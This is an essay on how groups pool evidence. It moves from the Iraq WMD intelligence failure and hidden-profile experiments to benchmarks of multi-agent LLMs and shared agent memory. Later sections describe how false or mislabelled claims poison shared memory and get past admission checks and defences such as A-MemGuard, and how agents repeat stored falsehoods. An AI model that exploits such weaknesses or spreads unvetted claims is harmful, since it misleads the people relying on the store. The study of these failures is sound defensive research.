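Shared evidence helps only if someone examines it. The CIA had circulated reports of a uranium deal between Niger and Iraq, one of which included the supposed text of the agreement. The State Department received copies of the documents in October 2002, and its intelligence bureau soon warned the other agencies that they might be fake. The CIA waited months to examine them. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One document gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7,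 2000", but that day was a Friday.

The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes did not change the conclusion that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme. The department still accepted that conclusion because it thought other signs, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and uranium, were enough to support it. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes.

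| Position | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No | No |

Each argument is rejected in two of these three positions, yet the conclusion is accepted in two, a pattern philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The drafters obscured it with the phrase "most agencies", and only a reader who compared the agencies' reasons could have noticed it. The Energy Department's position may not have been purely technical. Its analyst denied any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the claim.

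### Groupthink

The Senate committee concluded that analysts, collectors and managers shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and called this groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in the early 1970s to explain disastrous decisions such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In his theory, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. This is most likely when the group is isolated and under stress, its members have similar backgrounds, it has no method for comparing options, and its leader pushes a preferred solution.

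Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, overestimate how much the group agrees and put pressure on dissenters. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the group.

The committee reported four signs of groupthink: few alternatives considered, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform and collective rationalisation. The first two are weak evidence for Janis's explanation, because in his theory they are results of groupthink, and other causes can produce them too. The evidence of rationalisation, such as the explanation of the wall as a deception, is better. The pressure to conform was real but apparently not unusual. Some WINPAC analysts told the commission that managers rewarded judgements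 that fitted the consensus. But in a 2004 survey, 17% of WINPAC analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% in the CIA's analysis directorate as a whole.

The full theory has also done poorly in experiments. In an early test, Flowers (1977) found that groups proposed more solutions and used more facts when their leader encouraged discussion, but that their cohesion made no difference. Park (1990) reviewed 16 empirical studies and found only partial support. None showed that cohesion by itself led to groupthink, although Janis considered it the most important condition. Aldag and Fuller (1993) objected that most of the support came from case studies of known fiascos, in which researchers can easily find the symptoms they are looking for.

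### Jervis's objection

The Saltzman Institute's *Why Intelligence Fails* recounts that the CIA commissioned the political scientist Robert Jervis to study its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. Jervis later examined the Iraq estimate and argued that groupthink is the wrong explanation for its error. Janis's theory of groupthink concerns small groups that meet face to face and value their solidarity, but the estimate came from large, rival organisations that argued bitterly about the tubes. Many people outside these organisations also believed that Iraq had the weapons, and even Saddam Hussein's generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that it had none.

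Jervis also thinks many of the analysts' inferences were reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years. It made sense to read ambiguous evidence in light of this history. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have reversed their conclusion.

This defence is reasonable for a single failed search, but it weakens as independent failures accumulate. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that mobile laboratories exist, and a search would miss them 90% of the time. The analyst should still be 78% sure after one failed search, but only 58% sure after ten independent failures. If all ten searches fail for the same reason, such as good camouflage, they are weaker evidence against the laboratories, but they can never make the laboratories more likely to exist.

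In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for suspected laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". This was a mistake, because the failed searches fit at least as well with there being no laboratories. Over 12 years, the agencies did not produce a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

The commission's view is closer to Jervis's than it may seem, because it calls the initial hypothesis reasonable and doubts that more imaginative analysis would have led to the right answer. It blames the agencies mainly for accepting bad evidence and hiding how little evidence they had. Jervis's account is more convincing than the Senate committee's use of Janis, because a shared history and shared reports can produce the same error in people who feel no pressure to agree. Reid and colleagues' distinction between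 monoculture collapse and conformity bias applies here. Keeping the agencies further apart would have reduced conformity, but their analysts would still have remembered 1991 and read Curveball's reports.

Political pressure is another possible common cause. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change from earlier assessments to the 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. Senators on the committee disagreed publicly about this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. The commission found no case in which pressure had changed a judgement, though it relied heavily on analysts' own accounts. Pressure for war can't explain how the biological error began, because the agencies had already raised their assessment in 2000 based on Curveball's reports. It could have contributed to the growing certainty, however.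 The commission partly concedes this, saying that the approach of war made analysts more willing to accept dubious information.

### Rules for sources and structured dissent

Several reforms addressed the way reports had lost their warnings. Defense HUMINT began to reissue fabricated reports with the warning attached. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources, which should make it easier to tell whether reports corroborate each other or repeat the same source. Agencies that supply information for an estimate now had to verify their sources, and the CIA's operations staff and Defense HUMINT joined the drafting process from the start. These rules might well have exposed the 2002 estimate's dependence on Curveball. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic record of which finished reports relied on which source, so they could not easily find every briefing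 that a fabricator had affected. Designers of shared memory for AI agents are trying to build such records.

Other reforms were meant to produce more disagreement. The agencies already had "red teams" and devil's advocates, groups and individuals assigned to argue against a prevailing view, but used neither to test the assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. A 2004 intelligence reform act required alternative analysis. The commission welcomed this but wanted groups "licensed to be troublesome", which would challenge alarming conclusions as well as reassuring ones. It also wanted analysts to test alternative explanations throughout their work, because a red team that reviews only the finished judgement gets involved late.

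A devil's advocate who received only the estimate could have asked how many people stood behind the "multiple sensitive sources", but would have needed the CIA's internal messages to learn about the BND's warning. Assigned dissent may also work less well than genuine dissent. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who truly disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than one playing devil's advocate. Yet two WINPAC analysts who pressed the CIA to correct its assessments after the invasion had to leave the centre.

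There is little evidence on whether the reforms made estimates more accurate. In 2005 the commission considered it too early to judge the new procedures. Rules adopted in 2007 required analysts throughout the intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty and consider alternatives. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the structured techniques they had adopted. In a small sample, reports that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. That might have helped in 2002, when nobody had written up the possibility that Saddam was telling the truth, but it does not show that the analysts' judgements were right more often.

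## Experiments on groups that pool information

In the Curveball case, some people doubted the source, and others knew how much depended on him. Psychologists study this kind of problem with tasks called hidden profiles. Each member of a group knows different facts, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give a small example. Seven facts favour option A, and four equally convincing facts favour option B. Three people each know all four facts for B but only three for A, one that they all know and two that nobody else knows. Each person therefore prefers B, and B wins the vote 3–0. If they pooled their facts, A would win by seven to four.

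Discussion should move people towards A, since nobody can learn anything new in favour of B, but each person has to hear at least two of the four facts for A that only the others know before A comes out ahead. Suppose each person mentions any given fact with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. A listener therefore hears two or more of the four missing facts in 35% of discussions. The chance is lower if people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer, as Stasser and Titus expected.

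Even a thorough discussion can mislead people who weigh a point by how often they hear it. If all three members share everything they know, the group hears facts for B 12 times and facts for A 9 times. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* concerns this failure to correct for repetition, which also made Curveball's reports look like more evidence than they were.

### Choosing a student president

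In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive, four neutral and four unattractive features. B and C each had four attractive, eight neutral and four unattractive features. In 18 groups, every member read about all the features. In another 39 groups, each member read about all of A's unattractive features but only two of its eight attractive ones, and no two members read about the same attractive feature of A. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. They also collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory.

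When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, only 18% did, and one group never reached a decision. In 21 of the divided groups, members received facts that mostly favoured B. Discussion in those groups lowered the share of students who preferred A from 25% to 20% and raised B's share from 61% to 75%.

In the remaining divided groups, half the members received facts that favoured B and half received facts that favoured C. Stasser and Titus had hoped this disagreement would lead members to compare what they knew, but only 12% of these groups chose A, the best candidate. Across all the divided groups, seven chose A, and each of them included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

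Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups whose members each held only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of that time on facts they all knew. Conflicting interests don't seem to explain the failures. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

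A shared store of evidence should help with this problem. If the store has one entry for each of the eleven facts in the small example, every reader sees seven facts for A and four for B, however many people knew each fact beforehand. The students who read the full descriptions were in much the same position. Members would do better to read the store before they form an opinion, because people who already prefer an option tend to judge new facts in its favour. Experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared every fact.

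### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. In one task, four agents choose among three places of refuge. They all know that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and that a huge fire is blocking the truck. These facts are easy to overlook separately, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill.

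Li and colleagues designed three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments with people. The other 57 come from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts, before any discussion. Most agents therefore start with the wrong answer. This means the benchmark can't show how often divided facts mislead agents in ordinary work, but it does measure how well agents recover when that happens.

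Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Human groups did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 groups on three of the tasks that both attempted. Discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, about half of the way to the 60.4% that people achieved with all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3%, about a third of the way to the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 achieved with all the facts.

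Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were among the best models, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups did. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents noticed when others knew something they didn't ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts. Agents using weaker models tended to agree on East Town before anyone mentioned the facts about the tunnel. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well ask more questions. Still, *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes existing methods as only a partial solution.

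Li and colleagues tried several changes to the instructions and the discussion, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

| Change | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Agents reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Agents learn that others may have different facts | 36.7% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share all information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2% |
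| Two of the four agents argue against the others | 34.2% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before the discussion | 96.7% |

Forced disclosure worked far better than anything else, and even better than giving a single agent all the facts. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. An instruction to share everything achieved only half as much, presumably because the agents didn't follow it completely. Summaries didn't help, since they can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. A shared store that only recorded the discussion wouldn't solve these tasks for the same reason, but it would if every agent entered its facts before the discussion.

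Agents in HiddenBench can easily disclose what they know because each has only a few facts. An agent that has read a thousand pages has to choose what to pass on, as the workers in the due-diligence experiment did.

The gain from one dissenting agent is partly an artefact of these tasks, in which the popular option is always wrong. Agents told to dissent are more likely to reject that option from the start. Groups with one dissenter were already right 10% of the time before the discussion, compared with 0.8% for ordinary groups. But their accuracy also improved more during the discussion, by 39 percentage points compared with 23, so the dissenter probably helped bring out facts. The same instruction could do harm in a task where the popular option was right.

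Larger groups seemed to do worse. After discussion, groups of three were right 51% of the time, groups of four 32% and groups of seven 2%. The exact decline is uncertain because each group size had different tasks, and every size except four had only five to seven tasks. A simple structured communication procedure substantially improved results across model families.

### A good treatment abandoned too early

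In some situations, groups do worse because everyone sees all the evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who can use either an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that may be better or worse. They start with different beliefs about how likely the new treatment is to be better, and each uses the one that seems more promising. Researchers A and B choose the old treatment, and C and D choose the new one.

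Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. A disappointing result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes's rule each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with a belief of 0.66, or odds of 1.94. D's own result lowers the odds to 1.29, a belief of 0.56, and C's result lowers them further to 0.86, a belief of 0.46.

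| Researcher | Belief at the start | After own results only | After both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below 0.5 and everyone switches to the old treatment. They then get no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Both results are disappointing 16% of the time (0.4²), even though the new treatment is better.

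If D doesn't know about C's result, D tries the new treatment again. One good result would bring D's belief back to 0.66, and further good results could eventually persuade colleagues in contact with D. The group in this example fails because its beliefs determine which evidence it collects next, even though everyone reads the evidence and updates on it correctly. The opposite error corrects itself, because researchers who wrongly prefer the new treatment keep using it and getting results that count against it.

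Zollman simulated larger groups with a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. In each round, every researcher uses the method that seems better, then updates on their own results and their contacts' results. In a cycle, each researcher has two contacts. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results, as agents do when they put them in one store. Groups in the complete network reached the truth less often than groups in the cycle, but much faster when they succeeded. Among all possible networks of six researchers, four of the five most reliable had so few connections that removing any connection would have split the group in two.

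When the better method gives poor results by chance, only a few people in a sparse network see them, and the others may keep trying it. But good results spread slowly too. Later work by Zollman found that researchers with strong initial opinions can also keep a group from settling too early, because a few bad results don't change their minds. A community might therefore keep some variety without hiding any results.

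### How often the Zollman effect occurs

In Zollman's main simulations, the researchers faced a very hard problem because the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. In about 46% of experiments that try the better method 1,000 times, it succeeds fewer than 500 times, which wrongly suggests that it is worse than the old one. With a success rate of 51%, this happens in about 25% of experiments, and with 55%, in fewer than one in a thousand.

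*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with many other values. It varied the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the group size from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Sparse networks were noticeably more reliable only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the methods differed only slightly. Even a modest increase in that difference often removed the advantage. In easier problems, limiting communication only slowed the researchers down.

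Zollman reported that the ranking of the networks stayed the same when he changed the size of the difference. Rosenstock and colleagues covered a much wider range, so their result is the better guide to how common the problem is. They accept that the effect exists and might occur in real communities, but think that showing it does would require separate evidence. They also note that groups facing hard problems can improve in other ways, without the drawbacks of communicating less. Collecting larger batches of data before deciding is an obvious candidate, since the effect fades as batches grow.

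As a general rule, a company should therefore let its agents see one another's test results. If one supplier delivers on time far more often than another, a few dozen orders will show it. Sharing is riskier in a research system like Kosmos, where one analysis that wrongly finds no effect may steer all later tasks away from that effect.

### Groups that see each other's answers

In the hidden-profile and Zollman studies, group members can share their evidence, but people often see only what others have concluded. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate quantities several times and let some of them see other participants' estimates in between. The estimates moved closer together and participants became more confident, but their collective accuracy did not improve.

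Critics, including Simon Farrell in a published reply that used the same data, argued that individuals can benefit when disagreement falls. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, if disagreement falls while the group's error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the group's average estimate can also improve. This happened in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, because people who were more accurate at the start revised their estimates less. When one central person influenced everybody, the average was more likely to get worse. A shared store with a single official estimate may have a similar effect.

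Groups of AI agents can also converge for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last five encounters, and none can see what the whole group is doing. All agents in a group run on the same model.

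To study groups of thousands, the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word given every possible memory, then ran simulations with those probabilities. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, chosen because earlier work had found bias in them. In some groups, interaction strengthened a preference single agents already had. In others, agents with no preference developed one together, or the group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. For the pair "her" and "his", groups using two of the models converged on "her" and those using the other two converged on "his", although single agents had nearly identical tendencies.

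Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in 60% of runs. This rose to 72% for ten agents, 98% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand, even though single agents had no preference. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Either word is a correct answer in this game, so the results show how groups converge, not how often they are wrong. But they weaken the case for checking one group's answer against another's. Two separate groups of three agents given the pair above choose the same word about 52% of the time, hardly more than by chance. Two groups of a hundred agree 96% of the time without exchanging messages. Someone who saw only the matching answers might take them for independent confirmation, when they come from the same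 model and the same rules of interaction. Testing a single agent beforehand would not reveal the tendency either. Flint and colleagues used older models and did not test groups that mix different models, which might produce other patterns.

### Pooling evidence or conclusions

In Stasser and Titus's small example, three people unanimously choose B if they pool only their conclusions, but choose A if they pool their evidence, which favours A by seven facts to four. If a shared store records only the three votes, a reader can't tell that all of them depend on the same four facts for B, or that each voter knows something in favour of A that the others don't.

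Following other people's conclusions can still be a sensible shortcut. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) cites Zollman's argument that people who conform may in effect be pooling independent data. A doctor who adopts a treatment because nine colleagues prefer it benefits from nine doctors' experience if each colleague tried the treatment and reached their own view, but from only one doctor's experience if eight of them copied the ninth.

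Evidence is therefore usually the better thing to share, but sharing it can do harm when it also determines what the group tries next and a rejected option produces no further evidence. Suppose the pump company's purchasing agents share delivery records, and a good new supplier happens to be late with its first two orders. If every agent goes back to the old supplier, the record will never contain a third order. The risk is highest when the suppliers are nearly equal and the agents decide after a few orders. Hiding the two late deliveries from some of the agents would reduce this risk. Having one agent continue to place small orders with the new supplier would also reduce it, and all the agents could still see the complete record.

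## How false claims enter and spread in shared agent memory

If the pump company's purchasing agents share their delivery records, someone or something has to decide which records go into the shared store. An agent might report that an on-time delivery was late, and the other agents would then base their plans on the false report. The decision to let a claim into the store is called admission.

Tencent's Team Memory is one such store. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), its contents include "skills", which are procedures drawn from successful tasks. An agent that fixes bugs might load a map of the code and earlier repairs, while one that analyses requirements loads a wiki made from the team's documents. The project behind Team Memory gathered more than 20,000 GitHub stars within 90 days of its release in May. Stars measure interest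 better than use, but anyone can now run the software, and it works with agents such as Claude Code.

New entries in Team Memory are private until a user shares them, and users can review an entry and see its source, version and past use. But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about correcting a fact that other agents have already used, or about what happens when two agents' memories conflict. At the launch, one developer asked whose memory takes precedence if two agents write contradictory facts about the same code.

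### Six agents, one store and one reader

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which rules keep false claims out of a store and what happens when the rules fail. The test is called the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where "promotion" means admission to the store and "correlated" describes claims that look like separate evidence but come from one source.

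In each run, six agents share a store for six rounds. In some rounds an agent receives one or two short documents. It also reads the store, then proposes one-sentence claims and lists the documents and stored claims it based them on. An admission policy, either a fixed rule or an AI judge, can admit a claim, require more evidence, leave the claim with the agent, or abstain. Every agent can read an admitted claim from the next round on. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store, or replies "unknown".

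In one invented case, one agent reads on a web page that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while a second agent reads on another page that the board appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official register that confirms Kyle's appointment. A good policy would admit the claim about Kyle to shared memory and keep out the claim about Dain, but it must do this without being given the correct answer.

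Li and colleagues measure three things:

- False admission is the share of false claims that the policy lets into the store.
- Exposure is the number of times a reader consults the store while it contains a false claim.
- Adoption is the share of runs in which the final reader gives the false answer.

A policy can admit few false claims and still leave exposure high. With agents running the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a simple vote refused 89% of false claims, but exposure remained at 98% of its unfiltered level. The agents kept proposing the same falsehoods, and one admission was enough to expose every later reader.

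### What the reader does with a false claim

Li and colleagues ran 100 scenarios each with Llama, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and the much stronger Claude Opus 5. When the store held one false claim and no true claim on the subject, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the policy had admitted no claims, the reader always replied "unknown", so it did not make up answers.

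These figures are less surprising than they look because the instructions described the stored claims as vetted and told the reader to use nothing else. The facts were also invented, so nothing in any model's training could contradict them, and the reader had no grounds to doubt the claim about Dain.

Models resist false claims more when they know something about the subject. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a single agent that writes its conclusions into a store and later reads them again. When every record the agent retrieved about a real fact, such as a capital city, was false, it repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% of the time for those it knew best. But a company's internal facts, such as whether a particular pump is approved for home use, are more like invented facts, because models haven't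 learned them in training.

Having a true claim in the store greatly reduced false answers. When the store held one false claim and one true one, only 15% of 160 answers gave the false value alone. Another 29% gave both values, which at least alerts the user to the conflict. Claude mentioned the false value in 16% of its answers and Qwen in 60%, so some models used the true claim much better than others.

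The protection has limits. All these cases come from conflicts like the one in Croften, where an official record later supports the true claim and may have helped the reader choose it. With three or more false claims beside the true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value, though there were just 24 such cases. A rival claim also helps the reader only if the store keeps and returns both claims.

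### Rules for admission

The table compares five policies. Each range covers the four models, and the last column counts only scenarios that had a true answer.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
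| AI judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authoritative source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The majority vote admitted a claim if at least one cited document supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. This hardly helped, because a false claim usually cited the false document it came from.

Each AI judge ran on the same model as the agents and the reader. Qwen's judge admitted every claim, and Gemma's admitted nearly every one. The Llama and Claude judges rejected more than half, but they admitted false claims at a slightly higher rate than true ones (33% of false and 32% of true claims for Llama, 47% and 44% for Claude). They reduced adoption by admitting fewer claims, not by distinguishing true claims from false ones. In an extra test, Claude judged the claims of Qwen's agents and cut exposure roughly in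 half, which Qwen's own judge had not done. Claude may have done better because it is more capable or because it is a different model from the agents, but the experiment can't show which.

With all four models, a policy of requiring two independent sources, meant as a defence against repetition, rejected true claims more often than false ones. It admitted true claims only in the ten runs where one agent received two independent documents. In the Croften case, a web page and the official register both named Kyle, but they went to different agents, and each agent's claim cited only its own document. The policy apparently never counted the two documents together. Pooling the agents' evidence before counting sources might work much better, so these results don't show that the requirement itself is bad. Even with pooling, the requirement would cause problems in a company, where many true facts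 have just one source. The pump's approval, for example, may rest on a single letter from the regulator.

The policy that worked best admitted a claim if it had a recent, authoritative source, such as an official register, and nothing contradicted it. Under this policy, the reader gave the false answer in 6% to 9% of runs and still gave the true answer almost as often as when the store admitted everything. The reader was right 90% of the time in conflicts like the Croften one, but never in scenarios that combined a background fact with a later document, because there the policy admitted nothing.

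Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, a memory system that merges repeated entries, did not reduce adoption much. With Llama it absorbed 86% of the claims it received, mostly by merging false claims into false entries already in the store. A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory, checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with the nearest entries in the store. It admitted at least 82% of false claims with every model. With Claude it withheld about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

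A consistency check can make the problem worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the check favored whichever records, true or false, were already in the majority. When most records were false, it kept out the agent's own correct answers, and more than 99% of the store ended up false with every model tested.

### Copies, rewordings and labels

To find out what the policies were responding to, Li and colleagues gave one agent two documents in the same round. The second document was a word-for-word copy of the first, a reworded copy, or an independent source with an official label. They tested both true and false claims. The table shows how often the claim entered the store.

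| Policy | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Authoritative source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Exact knowledge of lineage | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

Whether a claim was true made little difference to whether it was accepted. The policy that required two sources compared only their wording, so it recognised an exact copy but usually accepted a reworded copy as a second source. "The pump is approved for home use" and "patients may operate the device in their own homes" would count as two sources, even if someone had derived the second from the first. A program that compared meanings let through only 10% of the false reworded claims, but it also refused most of the true ones, which also had only one source.

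The authoritative-source policy refused both kinds of copy when they looked like ordinary web text, but adoption rose to 70% when the reworded copy of a false claim had an official label. These mislabelled copies made up ten of the 100 runs with each model and accounted for every false claim that the policy admitted in the main experiment, so its overall adoption rate was about 7%. With twice as many false labels, it would have been about 14%. The figure therefore depends on how often the experimenters mislabelled a document, and a company would have to measure its own rate. Chen and colleagues similarly found that marking where stored records came from changed the outcome only when the marks matched whether the records were true.

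The last row of the table shows an ideal policy with exact information about which document came from which. It stopped every copy but still admitted 95% of the false claims that had a second, independent source, because separate sources can both be wrong.

Lineage can still be useful. Li and colleagues deliberately created pairs of independent documents with the same falsehood, and the practical risk depends on how often such pairs occur. An older paper on copied data gives a way to estimate that frequency.

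### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Discounting copied sources is an idea from database research. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, wanted to combine facts from many websites, some of which copy from others without saying so. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about everyone. Another has three wrong entries, and two more sources copied it, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five people.

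The copiers reveal themselves through their mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε and there are n equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer with probability

ε²/n.

If one source copies each value from the other with probability c, the chance that both have the same wrong answer is

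cε + (1 − c)ε²/n.

With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the probability of a shared mistake is 0.04% under independence and 16% under copying. A single shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by 400, while a single shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

Recognising shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues' program first estimates who copied, gives suspected copiers less weight in the vote, and picks the most likely answers. It then uses those answers to improve its estimate of the copying, and repeats the process. In the example, the three sources that place one scientist at the University of Washington end up with a combined 1.25 votes, compared with 1.85 for the two that place him at Google. The program gets four of the five employers right, and all five once it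 also estimates how accurate each source is.

Dong and colleagues then tried the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books. On 100 books that they could check against the covers, a majority vote was right 71% of the time. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and adding estimates of each shop's accuracy and a tolerance for similar spellings raised it to 89%. In simulations, estimating accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote, because copiers confirm each other's errors and so appear reliable.

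The method works when the sources have a long record in common, but most claims in Li and colleagues' benchmark had only one or two documents behind them. With three of the four models, it made exactly the same decisions as the rule that required two independent sources. A company store that runs for months could build a better record of which agents and documents share mistakes. It could also discount agents that share errors because they run on the same model. These agents would look like copiers even if they had never read each other's work, and their votes would deserve less weight, as copiers' votes do.

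The formula also shows that agreement between independent sources is less reliable when they tend to make the same error. With the values above and errors scattered over 100 possible answers, two independent sources that agree are both wrong only about 0.06% of the time. If everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer, two sources share it with probability ε², or 4%, and about 6% of their agreements are false. Outdated facts are a likely source of such shared errors. For example, two employees who separately look up the pump's warranty may both find last year's terms.

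### What rereading the store adds

Agents that read a store can repeat its contents, and their repetitions may look like new evidence. To measure this, Li and colleagues reran 60 scenarios under the policy that admits everything, but stopped the agents from reading the store while still letting the final reader use it.

| | Claude, reading the store | Claude, not reading | Qwen, reading the store | Qwen, not reading |
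|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims admitted, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Reader gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When the Claude agents couldn't read the store, they wrote about three quarters less, but almost as many false claims entered it. The false claims came from the documents, and rereading the store mainly increased apparent agreement.

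Extra agreement could not affect admission here because the policy admitted every claim. Under a policy that counts supporters, the same repetitions might lead to a false claim being admitted, but nobody has tested this in the benchmark. The task also gave agents few opportunities to draw new conclusions. The analysts who wrote about Iraq's chemical weapons repeated the report of a tanker truck and based further judgements on it, and agents that work on open-ended problems can do the same.

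Rereading can matter much more over a longer period. Chen and colleagues' agent kept adding records to a store that never deleted any. In most runs, false records either took over the store almost completely or dwindled to a small share. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended between these extremes. The first few steps largely determined which way a run went, so verified records helped more if they arrived early, and their timing mattered more than their number. The agent in these runs retrieved records at random. When it retrieved the most similar ones instead, as real systems usually do, the rate of takeover changed by 50 percentage points, so these rates may not apply to other stores.

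One remedy is to record which claims merely restate earlier ones, but agents don't report this reliably. Li and colleagues told agents to declare any stored claim they relied on, and Qwen's agents never declared one in the 60 main scenarios. A trace that used citations as well as declarations still missed 1,524 false statements by Llama's agents, most of which repeated a falsehood without naming a source. It also flagged 839 statements by Claude's agents that asserted nothing false, many of them cautious remarks about a false document. The store can log what each agent reads, but the log doesn't show which of those entries the agent then restated.

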